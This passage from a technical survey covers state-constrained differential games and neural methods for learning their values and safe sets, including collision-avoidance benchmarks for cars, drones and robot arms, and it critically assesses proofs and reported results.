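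Both results concern pursuit. *Zero-sum state constrained differential games* (Bettiol, Cardaliaguet and Quincampoix, 2006) extends the existence theorem to Bolza problems, whose payoff is a running cost plus a terminal cost. The value is again lower semicontinuous, and the paper gives conditions under which it is locally Lipschitz. Its method for repairing paths near the edge requires regions with a smooth boundary whose curvature varies continuously.

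The 2024 theorem of Bettiol and Rouot allows any closed regions, including ones with corners, if both players meet the Clarke cone condition. The dynamics and running costs may also change abruptly over time, as when a speed limit drops at a fixed moment, provided the total change is finite. The lower and upper values are then locally Lipschitz and satisfy Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations whose Hamiltonians use only inward velocities at the edge. Bettiol and Rouot need extra continuity assumptions on the dynamics and running costs to prove that the two values are equal.

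The stronger conditions in these theorems give a continuous value, while the weaker ones allow jumps. For a game with walls and corners, an engineer can test the Clarke cone condition directly at each boundary point. If the condition fails, the value may still exist, but a program that assumes it is continuous may fail.

### A leader and a follower with different rules

Feng and colleagues study games in which both players have constraints and the rules fix the order of play. Player 1, the leader, chooses a control for the whole game and announces it, and then Player 2, the follower, replies. With this fixed order, the game has only one value, so there is no need to prove that two values agree.

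Each player loses if the joint state of the game leaves that player's region. The regions may overlap or coincide. In a race between two cars, a collision puts both drivers out, but a driver who leaves the road loses alone. In football, the offside rule constrains the attacking team, and the defenders can exploit it with an offside trap.

A control of Player 1 is feasible if it leaves Player 2 at least one legal path and every legal path keeps the state in Player 1's region. Feng and colleagues impose the first condition so that Player 1 can't win by making the rules impossible to follow. The second condition is weaker than the one in the collision game because it ignores replies that would break Player 2's own rules.

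Player 2 may be in an allowed state but unable to avoid breaking the rules later. The method therefore works backwards to find the states from which Player 2 can obey the rules until the end, then works forwards from the start through only those states. Feng and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the states Player 2 can legally reach. To make the computation practical, they enclose the sets in ellipsoids, which can only make Player 1's guarantee more conservative.

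Their numerical example is

x₁' = x₁ + x₂/2 + u, x₂' = 3x₁/2 + x₂ + v,

with u between −1.4 and 0, v between 0 and 2, and a start at the origin. The game lasts 1.5 seconds and the payoff is x₁ − x₂ at the end. Player 1 must keep both coordinates between −6 and 6, and Player 2 must stay in a rotating ellipse. The program guarantees Player 1 a payoff of at most −1.59. When Feng and colleagues then computed Player 2's best legal reply, it achieved only −3.67, so the guarantee was too cautious by about 2.08.

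They report a value of 3.85 when Player 2 isn't confined to a region, and present the difference as evidence that an opponent's constraints matter. But their equations can't produce a payoff of 3.85. The system is linear, so each control contributes separately to the final payoff. Any positive v lowers the payoff, and the u most favourable to Player 2 raises it to only about 1.73. If Player 1 waits about 0.29 seconds and then holds u = −1.4, the payoff is at most about −0.17 and the state stays within Player 1's limits against any v. The reported 3.85 may be another bound loosened by the ellipsoids.

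Player 2's region still lowers the value considerably, from about −0.17 to −3.67 or less. If Player 1 held u = −1.4 throughout and Player 2 held v = 0, the state would end near (−7, −8), well outside the ellipse. Player 2 has to use a positive v to stay inside it, which lowers the payoff.

The fixed order puts Player 1 at a disadvantage, because Player 1 can't respond to anything once the game begins. Feng and colleagues suggest that Player 1 could instead announce a simple feedback rule, such as one that depends linearly on the state.

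### The existence proof for hidden targets

None of these theorems covers the football game with a hidden target, where the players share one constraint and only the attacker knows the payoff. Ghimire and colleagues state a theorem that such games have a value. Their proof adapts Cardaliaguet's 2007 proof for games without state constraints.

The proof begins with a lemma that the lower and upper values are Lipschitz on the feasible set. Ghimire and colleagues don't prove it but refer to the corresponding lemma in Cardaliaguet's paper. That lemma holds without a constraint, for the same reason that W can't jump. When there is a constraint, the same controls may be safe from one state and unsafe from a nearby one. The repair described above fixes this, but it needs a condition such as Soner's, and the 2024 paper lists none.

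The wedge is a counterexample to the lemma. Its velocities are bounded and don't depend on the state. Its payoff is Lipschitz and lies between 1 and 3, so the earlier problem with negative payoffs doesn't arise. The function x₁ − |x₂| is unbounded, but clipping it to [−1, 1] leaves C unchanged. The example becomes a game with one-sided information if Player 2 has a single control that has no effect and both types of Player 1 have the same payoff. Isaacs's condition then holds trivially. All the listed assumptions are met, yet V jumps by 1.8 between feasible states.

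The theorem refers to assumptions 1 to 5, but the paper lists only four. A missing fifth assumption about the edge of C could make the lemma hold. But if that assumption were Soner's condition, the theorem would no longer apply to the football game.

The proof uses the lemma to build a strategy for Player 2. It divides the states into small patches, chooses a nearly optimal strategy for one state in each patch, and uses that strategy throughout the patch. This works if the value hardly changes within a patch. Ghimire and colleagues choose patches that don't cross the edge of the feasible set, where V becomes infinite, but they don't account for jumps in V inside the set. The last step uses a comparison theorem from the unconstrained game, and someone would have to check that it still holds for values that jump. The incorrect differential equation is a separate gap in the same proof.

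So the proof doesn't establish the theorem, but the theorem could still be true. The wedge game has a value because only one player is active, so the order of play makes no difference. The boat at the buoy isn't a counterexample either, because its lower and upper values no longer differ under the rules of Ghimire and colleagues, who let both players randomise and require a short delay before either can react. Player 2 can toss a coin to choose the direction of the current's first push. The engine can't match both directions, so the boat leaves the buoy with probability at least one half, and the expected payoff is infinite in either order of play.

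One possible repair is to work with lower semicontinuous values, as the existence proofs for separate regions do, but someone would have to extend those proofs to a shared constraint and a hidden payoff. When both players know the payoff, another approach is to use Lee and Tomlin's continuous auxiliary value, except in the borderline cases where W is exactly zero. This approach is harder with a hidden target because a budget limits every payoff instead of the average.

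The lemma also matters for the computation. Fitting the value networks only on the feasible set removes the jump from finite to infinite values, but a jump like the one at the wedge would remain in the training data. A continuous network would smooth out that remaining jump, and near it the network could output a payoff that the attacker can't achieve.

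## Two cars at an intersection: teaching a neural network a value that jumps

In most of the games so far, Player 2 gains from a violation, but two drivers approaching an intersection without traffic lights both want to avoid a crash. Each would also like the other to give way. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a general-sum game, in which each player has a separate payoff and one player's loss need not be the other's gain. Neither driver fits the role of Player 2, so we call them Car 1 and Car 2.

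Each car drives straight along its own road and controls its acceleration u, between −5 and 10 m/s². Car i has travelled dᵢ metres and moves at vᵢ metres per second. The game lasts 3 seconds. Apart from a tiny reward for distance covered, car i wants to minimise

(vᵢ(T) − 18)² + ∫ (uᵢ² + Pᵢ) dt.

The first term rewards a return to 18 m/s, and uᵢ² measures effort. The collision penalty Pᵢ is 10,000 per second while both cars are in the area where the roads cross, and zero otherwise.

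### Two values instead of one

In a zero-sum game, one function gives both players' values, because one is the negative of the other. Here each car has its own value, and the two equations are coupled. For Car 1,

∂V₁/∂t + v₁ ∂V₁/∂d₁ + v₂ ∂V₁/∂d₂ + u₁ ∂V₁/∂v₁ + u₂ ∂V₁/∂v₂ + u₁² + P₁ = 0,

where uᵢ = −½ ∂Vᵢ/∂vᵢ, cut off at the limits on acceleration. Car 2's control depends on the slope of V₂, so nobody can solve for V₁ alone. (The 2023 paper prints the equation with the signs for a reward and the final condition with the sign for a loss. We use losses throughout.)

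Suppose the crossing area is 5 m long and both cars are 20 m short of it at 20 m/s. Car 1 needs 40 m to stop, so it can't avoid entering the area, and a hostile Car 2 could force a crash by copying its acceleration. This state would therefore be infeasible in a zero-sum game. If both drivers want to avoid the crash, Car 1 can accelerate fully and clear the area after 1 second, while Car 2 brakes fully and enters it after 1.17 seconds. Zhang and colleagues prefer separate payoffs because the zero-sum version is often too cautious. With separate payoffs, though, Car 1's safety depends on Car 2 braking.

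The cars could also swap roles, so the game can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither car gains by deviating alone. Zhang and colleagues start their solver from four guesses, in which each car either accelerates or brakes, and keep the solution with the best total payoff. Two real drivers would have to agree on the same equilibrium. The differential equations may not determine a single equilibrium either. *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* describes two-player games whose equations have infinitely many admissible solutions.

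Separate payoffs can make a value jump even without a constraint. In an example from *Universal Nash Equilibrium Strategies for Differential Games* (2013), a point moves along a line at a speed of up to 1 for one unit of time. The first player steers the point and wants it to finish as far from 0 as possible. The second player has no control and wants it to finish as far to the right as possible. The point ends near 1 if it starts just right of 0, and near −1 if it starts just left of 0. The first player's value is therefore continuous, but the second player's jumps by 2 at 0.

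### How a network misses a jump

A physics-informed network, like the one that learned the football game's infeasible set, is trained to satisfy the differential equation only at sampled points. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem this can cause with a function of one variable on the interval from −1 to 1. Its slope is zero except for an infinitely narrow spike at 0, where the function rises by 1, and its value at the right end is 0, so the function is −1 left of the spike and 0 right of it. Random samples almost surely miss the spike, and the flat line at 0 satisfies the equation at every other point, so the network can learn the flat line instead of the jump.

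Widening the spike helps only a little. If the function rises across a band 0.01 wide, there is still about a 61 per cent chance that 100 random samples will all miss the band.

The error spreads because the equation contains only the slopes of the value, and its level is fixed only by the final condition at time T. If the two cars cross the 5 m area together at 20 m/s, they spend 0.25 seconds in it and each incurs a penalty of 2,500. A network that misses this penalty can give a value 2,500 too low at every earlier point on the path and still satisfy the equation there. Comparing that value with the true value at the start would reveal the error, but the game specifies only the values at the end.

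About a fifth of the states that Zhang and colleagues sampled for the intersection lead to a collision, but the samples are sparse where the value changes quickly.

### Three remedies

The first remedy is hybrid learning, which adds solved examples to the training. Pontryagin's maximum principle gives equations for a single optimal path and its costates, which are the slopes of the value along that path. The states are known at the start and the costates at the end, so a solver has to find a path that fits both. The network then trains on the values and costates of 1,000 such paths, as well as on the equation for the value. Most of the useful paths are near-collisions, so the team drew the starting states from a small region where both cars have similar distances and speeds, which requires knowing in advance which states are hard to learn.

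The second remedy, value hardening, starts with a gentle penalty and steepens it in 50 stages, each starting from the network trained in the previous one. In an earlier version of the study, *Approximating Discontinuous Nash Equilibrial Values of Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2022), Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues warn that the steeper the penalty, the fewer samples fall where the value changes.

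The third uses the auxiliary value from the pond game. One network estimates A, the worst future violation, and another estimates B, the payoff without the constraint. The auxiliary value is max{A, B − z}.

The team compared these with training on the equation alone and on solved paths alone. For the intersection they used:

| Method | Training data | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 122,000 random states | 195 |
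| Solved paths only | 1,700 paths (105,400 points) | 194 |
| Hybrid | 1,000 paths (62,000 points) and 60,000 random states | 193 |
| Hardening | 122,000 random states | 195 |
| Extra variable | 1.3 million random states | 600, on a larger processor |

All the methods except the extra-variable method used a softened penalty in training, because the solver for single paths does not converge with a sharp penalty.

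### What happened when the networks drove

Besides the intersection, the team tested two cars meeting on a narrow road, two cars swapping lanes, and two drones on crossing courses. Each problem's dimension includes time. In each test, they used the learned values to steer both players from up to 600 starting states and counted the collisions that the solved paths had avoided.

| Scenario | Dimension | Equation only | Hardening | Extra variable | Solved paths only | Hybrid |
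|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 5 | 84.8% | 0.67% | 42.3% | 1.67% | 0% |
| Narrow road | 9 | 81.3% | 95.2% | 48.3% | 2.17% | 1.67% |
| Lane swap | 9 | 30.2% | 23.0% | 46.2% | 0.33% | 0% |
| Drones | 13 | 75.8% | not tested | not tested | 0.17% | 0% |

The solved paths account for most of the improvement. In 600 tests, the hybrid had ten fewer collisions than solved paths alone at the intersection, three fewer on the narrow road, two fewer in the lane swap and one fewer with the drones. Zero collisions in 600 tests is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.5 per cent.

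Hardening worked at the intersection but failed on the narrow road, where it needed much more training. In a separate test with a very gentle penalty, it converged within 20,000 iterations per stage at the intersection but took more than 110,000 on the narrow road.

The intersection results above are for two aggressive drivers. A cautious driver treats the crossing area as starting two car widths earlier. The next table gives the average error in the value, followed by the collision rate.

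| Method | Both aggressive | One of each | Both cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 3.39; 84.8% | 15.33; 83.3% | 114.67; 83.5% |
| Hardening | 4.17; 0.67% | 79.35; 0.50% | 21.76; 8.50% |
| Extra variable | 28.30; 42.3% | 123.79; 42.7% | 130.53; 16.5% |
| Solved paths only | 0.57; 1.67% | 10.58; 4.50% | 3.49; 4.33% |
| Hybrid | 0.46; 0% | 9.43; 3.50% | 1.00; 1.33% |

A small error in the value doesn't guarantee safe driving. With two aggressive drivers, the equation-only network had a smaller error than hardening but crashed more than a hundred times as often. With one driver of each type, hardening had a large error but crashed less often than the hybrid.

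The team also hid the drivers' types, so each car had to infer the other's type from its accelerations. When both drivers were aggressive but each initially thought the other was probably cautious, and both knew about this mistake, the hybrid network crashed in 2 per cent of tests and the network trained on solved paths alone crashed in 8 per cent.

The network's activation function, which shapes each neuron's output, also affected the hybrid's collision rate at the intersection. Replacing the smooth function tanh with relu, whose slope jumps, raised the rate from 0 to 19.8 per cent.

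### Learning the slope

A car chooses its acceleration from the slope of the value, so a network can identify the dangerous states correctly and still lead the car to choose a poor acceleration. At the intersection, the extra-variable network drew the boundary of the unsafe states well, but its cars crashed in 42.3 per cent of tests. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on solved paths, including their costates, its cars drove about as safely as the hybrid's. Both methods did worse without the costates.

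The constraint function printed for the intersection may have made learning harder. It is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, although the theory requires a continuous function. With enough budget, the auxiliary value is 0 at every safe state, so its slope cannot guide the car. A signed distance to the crossing area would avoid this problem, but the narrow-road constraint uses a distance and the method still led to crashes in 48.3 per cent of those tests.

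The theory also has a problem. In the zero-sum game, the auxiliary value is continuous because the players can use the same controls from two neighbouring states. When each car has its own payoff, the other car's equilibrium strategy may switch from braking to accelerating between those states. This is why the second player's value jumps in the example without a constraint, and subtracting a budget z from the payoff does not remove the jump.

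The solved paths are open-loop equilibria, in which each car fixes its whole plan against the other's plan, but the differential equations describe cars that respond to the current state. When the cars have separate payoffs, the two kinds of equilibrium can differ, because a car may gain by provoking a reaction. At the intersection, Zhang and colleagues found that the two sets of values were close and got closer on a finer grid, but they could not check this in 9 or 13 dimensions. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (Varga, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) approximates the equilibrium in which players respond to the current state by repeatedly solving short open-loop games. The method accepts hard constraints, but its error bound covers only games without them.

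### One network for many kinds of driver

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Nash Equilibrial Hamiltonian for Two-Player Collision-Avoiding Interactions* that, with a sharp penalty, the costate for a car's position stays constant except for one jump when the path enters the crossing area and another when it leaves. A few numbers per path are enough to describe it, which makes costates easier to learn than they look.

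*Pontryagin Neural Operator for Solving General-Sum Differential Games with Parametric State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2024) uses costates without solving any games beforehand. A second network estimates the costates, and the program uses these estimates to drive the cars forward to time T, where the costates are known from the final payoff. The program then runs the costate equations back along the same path and trains both networks to reduce the mismatch. A car that drives through the crossing area has to cross its narrow edge, which random points can easily miss.

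The model also takes as input each driver's type, which is one of five levels of caution, so there are 25 possible pairs. The team trained the model on four pairs, tested it on all 25, and compared the results with those of a hybrid model built the same way. Excluding starting states from which a physical crash was unavoidable, the Pontryagin model had fewer collisions for 16 pairs, the hybrid had fewer for four, and they tied for five. Averaged over all the pairs, the collision rate was about 1.5 per cent for the Pontryagin model and 4.9 per cent for the hybrid.

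The Pontryagin model's advantage came entirely from pairs that neither model had trained on. For a training pair, an aggressive driver and a very cautious one, the hybrid crashed in 0.5 per cent of tests and the Pontryagin model in 1 per cent. For two drivers at the second level, an untrained pair, the hybrid crashed in 18.8 per cent and the Pontryagin model in 2.83 per cent. The Pontryagin model took 27 hours to train, and the hybrid took 37, including the time to solve the paths.

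*Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) tests the hybrid model again on the narrow road, the lane swap and the drones. On the narrow road, the distance that counts as a collision varies from 1.5 to 2.5 m with the drivers' types. The hybrid trained on the equation and 1,000 solved paths per scenario, while the comparison model trained on 2,000 solved paths alone. Both took about the same total computing time, 24 to 33 hours. The hybrid had fewer collisions on both familiar and new types, and the comparison model did especially badly with the drones. The equation helped much more than it did for a single pair of drivers, probably because solved paths for four pairs give little information about the other 21. The study did not include the Pontryagin model, so that model's advantage remains untested in more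 than five dimensions.

### Smoothing, budgets and certificates in 2026

Two of the remedies reappeared in 2026 in problems where the agents cooperate. *PI-SONet* sharpens a collision barrier in stages, as value hardening does. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, with Lei Zhang among its authors, uses the extra variable again and adds training on the slopes of the value. It also calculates the best budget directly from the two networks, so the agents don't have to search for it at every step. All the agents share one cost, so the method doesn't have to handle another player's conflicting payoff.

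Adams, Cullen and Alpcan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games*, keep separate payoffs. They add a term to the equation that smooths the value, shrink that term during training, and then use verification software to bound the equation's error over the whole region instead of only at samples. From this they calculate the most that any player could gain by deviating alone:

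(T − t₀)(2δ₁ + 2νM) + 2δ₂.

Here δ₁ is the largest error in the smoothed equation, δ₂ is the largest error in the final condition, and νM accounts for the smoothing. In a zero-sum chase with a known solution, the learned value was within 0.66 of the exact value, according to a similar bound. In a game with three pursuers, one evader and 24 state variables, the possible gain was at most 22, although an estimate based on the average training error was about 0.06.

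A bound of this kind would show that the flat line in the one-variable example is wrong, because the bound accounts for the spike that the samples missed. At the intersection, a network that missed a penalty rate of 10,000 would have a bound of about 60,000 over three seconds. The large bound would show that the network had failed but would not fix it. Adams and colleagues leave hard state constraints to future work.

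### How large should the penalty be?

As with the football attacker's bluff, a finite penalty can make a small risk of a collision worth taking. Suppose a driver could remove the risk by braking at 5 m/s² for one second, which carries an effort penalty of 25. The penalty for a collision is 2,500, as before. If the other car fails to give way once in 200 encounters, the expected collision penalty is 12.5, so the driver does better not to brake.

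For braking to be worthwhile against a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, the crash penalty would have to exceed 25 million. The network would then have to represent values from near zero to 25 million, and an error of one millionth of that range would be as large as the penalty for braking. A larger crash penalty also makes the value steeper at the edge of the crossing area, and a sharper edge contains fewer samples. With the softening used in 2023, the crash penalty rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its full rate over 0.88 m, about 1 per cent of the range of positions sampled.

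A penalty that accumulates over time can permit a collision even without randomness. If the penalty has a sharp edge, overlapping in the crossing area for 5 milliseconds adds only 50 to each car's loss, while braking fully for the whole game adds 75. A single penalty of 1,700 for any overlap would rule this out from the starting speeds in the tests, because every safe path has a smaller loss.

An infinite payoff rules out both the gamble and the brief overlap, but a program then has to learn the feasible set separately, as in the football game. An infinite payoff also gives drivers no guidance once a violation is unavoidable, whereas a finite penalty still gives them a reason to keep the violation short. This matters for the most cautious pair of drivers, for whom 61 per cent of the starts tested in 2024 led to a violation of their enlarged crossing area.

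Both approaches remain in use for driving. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a finite penalty for coming too close in the same objective as speed and effort. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) computes trajectories for six cars at an intersection under shared hard collision constraints, so the cars can't accept a collision to get a better payoff, and no network has to learn the jump.

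## Systems of up to 80 dimensions: how far learned safe sets can be trusted

Grid programs stop being practical at about five dimensions, but a robot arm with seven joints has 14, one angle and one speed per joint. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a time and a state and returns B, the smallest buffer under best play. They trained it on the capped equation at random states, working backwards from the final time. The network that later learned the football game's infeasible set was trained the same way.

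Bansal and Tomlin's main design choice was to use sine functions as the network's activation functions. Their slopes vary smoothly, while the slopes of a relu network jump, and both the equation and Player 1's best control depend on the slopes of B. The memory needed depends on how complicated B is rather than on a number of grid points. They demonstrated the method on three vehicles avoiding one another (nine dimensions) and on cars in a narrow passage (ten dimensions).

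### Two ways to be wrong

As in the football game, marking an unsafe state as safe breaks the guarantee, while marking a safe state as unsafe only gives Player 1 less room to manoeuvre. The first error is called a false negative in papers where "positive" means unsafe, and a false positive in papers where it means safe.

The line of cells from the football discussion shows how each error enters the constrained value V. Player 1 adds 0 or 1 to the cell number, Player 2 then adds 0 or −2, and cells 0 and below are forbidden. With one step left, cell 1 is infeasible and all higher cells are feasible. Suppose a network gets a single cell wrong at that step, and the recursion then runs correctly for one more step:

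| Cell, 2 steps left | True V | Cell 1 wrongly marked safe | Cell 2 wrongly marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ∞ | 4 | ∞ |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | ∞ |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

For the third column, the network can give cell 1 any value up to 4. Cell 2 now has a finite value, although Player 2 can force a violation from it. The error is worse at cell 3, because cell 3 is feasible. Player 1 should move up from there, but stays because a push into cell 1 now looks harmless. Player 2 then pushes and forces the violation one step later.

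In the last column, Player 1 never takes a risk. But cell 3 is lost, and from cell 4 Player 1 moves up unnecessarily and gets a worse result, 6 instead of 5.

### What the largest benchmarks measure

Several methods published in 2026 try to make the learned B more accurate. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses no slopes. Its program works backwards in time steps, as in the football game. To find a good control, it tries each component at its upper and lower limits while holding the others fixed, and compares the network's values at the resulting states. In continuous time, testing only the limits is enough if the controls enter the dynamics linearly, because the best control is then at a limit, like full braking. A second network learns to imitate these choices. The program cuts long games into time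 windows and trains a separate network for each, working backwards from the last window.

In an eight-second version of the narrow passage, with both cars under Player 1's control, the method succeeded from 99.7 per cent of typical starts when it used windows, but from 9.3 per cent when it used one network for the whole period.

In discrete time, the best control may lie between the limits. Feng and colleagues give the example of a system on a knife-edge ridge, where any full-strength move leads to a fall. They prove that, without an opponent, allowing only full-strength controls can only make the result too cautious, and that this effect disappears as the time step shrinks. Restricting Player 2 in the same way weakens the opponent, so the result may count unsafe states as safe.

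Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, treat problems without an opponent. They use one step Δ₁ in time and another step Δ₂ along the motion:

B(t, x) = min{ b(x), (1 − β) B(t + Δ₁, x) + β · max over u of B(t, x + Δ₂ f(x, u)) },

where β = Δ₁/(Δ₁ + Δ₂). The unknown function at time t appears on both sides, so the program starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most β. If the two steps are equal, ten applications divide it by at least 1,024. Other learning methods get the same stability by discounting the future, which changes the answer. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solutions of their formula converge to the true B as both steps shrink, provided that f and b are bounded and Lipschitz in the state. The theorem doesn't cover the network's own error.

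To be cautious, the method trains on the lower of two estimates, one from the formula and one from simulating the learned controls. The learned controls can't do better than optimal ones, so the simulation's estimate is never too high if the values at later times are correct. With an opponent, it could be too high, because the simulated opponent might play badly.

*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which the best controls have no formula, such as a chase where the evader slows down when turning hard. Its method finds the controls numerically at each sample, then treats them as constants when adjusting the network. The paper proves that the training gradient is still exact, because near the optimum a small change in the controls has no first-order effect on the Hamiltonian. This does not guarantee that the learned safe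 set is correct. The proof also requires closed, bounded and convex control sets, dynamics that are smooth in the controls, Isaacs's condition and a single best pair of controls. The last requirement fails where turning left and turning right are equally good.

In the next table, a network "accepts" a state if it marks it as one from which Player 1 can succeed.

| Method | Largest test | Opponent | Wrongly accepted |
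|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 80 dimensions | none | 2.1% of states that fail |
| Lee and colleagues | 40 dimensions | none | 3.0% of accepted states |
| Li and colleagues | 50 dimensions | 25 pursuers | 3.6% of accepted states |

The percentages have different denominators, which can make a large difference. In the narrow passage, the network accepted all 100,000 typical starts, and 286 of them failed. Its wrong acceptances were therefore 0.3 per cent of the states it accepted, but 100 per cent of the states that failed.

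These systems are also easier than their dimensions suggest. Those with 40 and 80 variables split into small problems, which is why a true answer is available for comparison. The 50-dimensional game consists of 25 pursuer–evader pairs that don't affect each other's motion. A machine with 50 interacting variables could be much harder. Feng and colleagues' own tests against an opponent have only four and ten dimensions. In the ten-dimensional test, their two pursuers caught a standard planner's evader in 88 per cent of games, while the planner's own pursuers caught the same evader in 36 per cent. That is good evidence that their pursuers play well, but it doesn't establish that the learned set is right.

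Li and colleagues had no reference solution in 50 dimensions, so they simulated games from 2,048 starting states. The test uses a learned opponent instead of the worst possible one, so an unsafe state can pass if that opponent plays badly.

Counting random states can also hide errors at the edge of the set. Lee and colleagues compared their method, Contract2Reach, with a version of DeepReach that also trains on simulated plans. In 40 dimensions the DeepReach version did better by volume, with only 0.25 per cent of its accepted states failing. But when they examined 100 two-dimensional slices, its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72, including nine where it drew no boundary. Contract2Reach got the number wrong in 27 and always drew a boundary. Random samples almost never land on these slices, but a controller has to make its critical decisions at the boundary. The original DeepReach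 failed more crudely on a simple vertical drone. It marked nearly every state as safe, and 81 per cent of the states it accepted failed.

### Pushing the network towards caution

The DeepReach loss penalises errors in both directions equally, so B can come out too high as easily as too low. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, train the network to err on the low side. Let h be the time left and define

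e = ∂B/∂h − H(x, ∇B).

The true value satisfies B ≤ b and e ≤ 0, with equality in at least one of them at every state. A subsolution only has to satisfy the inequalities, and it never exceeds the true value. If a subsolution B is smooth, e ≤ 0 means that Player 1 always has a control that stops B from falling along the path, whatever Player 2 does. Since B is never above the buffer b, the buffer never drops below B's starting value. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at least that value.

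The first inequality holds by construction. The network's raw output N enters as

B = b(x) − h · ln(1 + exp N(h, x)).

The logarithm is always positive, so B is below b at all earlier times and equal to it at the end.

Training has to enforce the second inequality. Givens and colleagues aim for e ≤ −ε instead of e ≤ 0, so that a small training error still leaves e below zero. One loss term penalises only values of e above −ε. This term alone would let B fall until every state counted as unsafe. A second term therefore penalises the smaller of |e + ε| and b − B, which pushes one of the two inequalities towards equality at each state. A third term, with a small weight, penalises values of e below −ε.

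If B is the true value and B_ε the exact solution of the equation with the margin, then

B − εh ≤ B_ε ≤ B.

The unsafe set of B_ε therefore contains every truly unsafe state, and any safe state it includes has a true buffer of at most εh. For the braking vehicle at 20 m/s with 8 seconds left, a margin of 0.1 m/s would move the threshold from 40 m to at most 40.8 m. This guarantee assumes the right dynamics and an exact solution, but a trained network only approximates the solution.

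For the network itself, Givens and colleagues prove that if e is at most δ at every time and state, then the learned B satisfies B ≤ δT at all truly unsafe states, where T is the length of the game. Raising the threshold from 0 to δT then restores the guarantee. They also prove that a network with e ≤ −ε everywhere remains conservative when the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by up to ε. Both results require a bound that holds everywhere, but the δ they estimate from 200,000 samples holds on 99 per cent of the domain, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The remaining 1 per cent could contain a missed spike like the one that made the networks fail at the intersection.

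Random samples can also miss failures at kinks. Suppose a point moves at up to 1 m/s between two walls that start 2 m apart and each close in at 0.5 m/s. The buffer b is the distance to the nearer wall. On either side of the centre line, the point can move away from the nearer wall faster than that wall approaches, so a learned B practically equal to b passes both inequalities there. This B gives the centre a buffer of 1 m, although the walls meet there after 2 seconds. One of the inequalities fails on the centre line, where b has a kink, but random samples almost surely miss that line. The conditional result rules this case out by assuming that B is smooth. But when three cars have to avoid one another, the natural buffer is the smallest of three distances, which has kinks like this.

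In tests, ConDR labelled unsafe states as safe less often than DeepReach did. For the two-aircraft game in its six original coordinates, DeepReach missed 1.23 per cent of the unsafe states and ConDR missed 0.06 per cent. However, ConDR wrongly excluded 0.65 per cent of the safe states, compared with 0.32 per cent for DeepReach. The team then used each network as a safety filter. The aircraft fly straight until B falls to zero, when the filter takes over. The table gives the collision rates.

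| Test | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 dimensions, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Two aircraft, 3 dimensions, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 dimensions, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Two aircraft, 6 dimensions, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three cooperating cars, 9 dimensions | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 dimensions | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

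The aircraft all started from states known to be safe, so best play would have avoided every collision. The 7.8 per cent in six dimensions is therefore a failure of control, from a network that had classified almost every unsafe state correctly. The filter waits until B reaches zero and then steers by its slopes, and either can go wrong. (The cars and the quadrotor started at a distance from danger, but nobody could check that those starts were safe.)

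Extra caution doesn't necessarily help the controller either. Without the loss terms that stop B from sinking, the network marked every state as unsafe. The filter was then always in control, and against the simple pursuer in three dimensions the collision rate rose to 34.8 per cent, about twice the rate with no filter.

Raising DeepReach's threshold after training is a simpler way to get a cautious set. In six dimensions this works about as well as ConDR, since the two methods' unsafe sets have almost the same volume when both miss equally few unsafe states. In three dimensions ConDR is clearly better, because DeepReach needs a higher threshold to avoid all collisions and then intervenes at least 60 per cent more often.

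### Planning inside a learned safe set

A filter corrects a controller that was designed without regard to safety. Wang and colleagues instead compute the safe set first and then optimise performance within it. Their controller, mentioned earlier with the braking vehicle, makes short plans that must all end inside the control-invariant set. If one plan satisfies this, another always exists at the next step, because Player 1 can keep the rest of the old plan and add a step that stays in the set. The proof assumes an exact safe set, an exact model, a safe start and no opponent.

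The method was tested on a simulated robot arm with 14 state variables and weakened motors, which had to move a heavy load around an obstacle. Each step lasted 0.04 seconds. The table gives the share of 100 trials without a collision.

| Steps planned ahead | Planning alone | Planning plus a filter | Plans that end in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 70% | 83% | 81% |
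| 10 | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 | 84% | 82% | 88% |

The learned set helps most when plans are short. In simulation, the filter did about as well as the new method. But on a real robot arm, the new method was safe in eight of ten trials, compared with four for the filter and three for planning alone.

In theory the method should succeed 100 per cent of the time, but it failed 83 times in simulation. Of those failures, 72 began when the solver couldn't find a plan ending in the learned set, although the arm was still inside it. The learned function changes quickly in places, which makes it hard for a solver to work with. A larger safety margin is the usual remedy for errors in the set, but Wang and colleagues found that it could make this problem worse, because the solver then has a tighter condition to meet.

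Even with a perfect safe set and solver, this method doesn't always achieve the constrained value V. It achieves V if each plan runs to the final time T and has to be safe only until then. Requiring permanent safety excludes some good endings, such as finishing close to the wall at high speed. Wang and colleagues suggest using the safe set for the remaining time, which would remove this loss.

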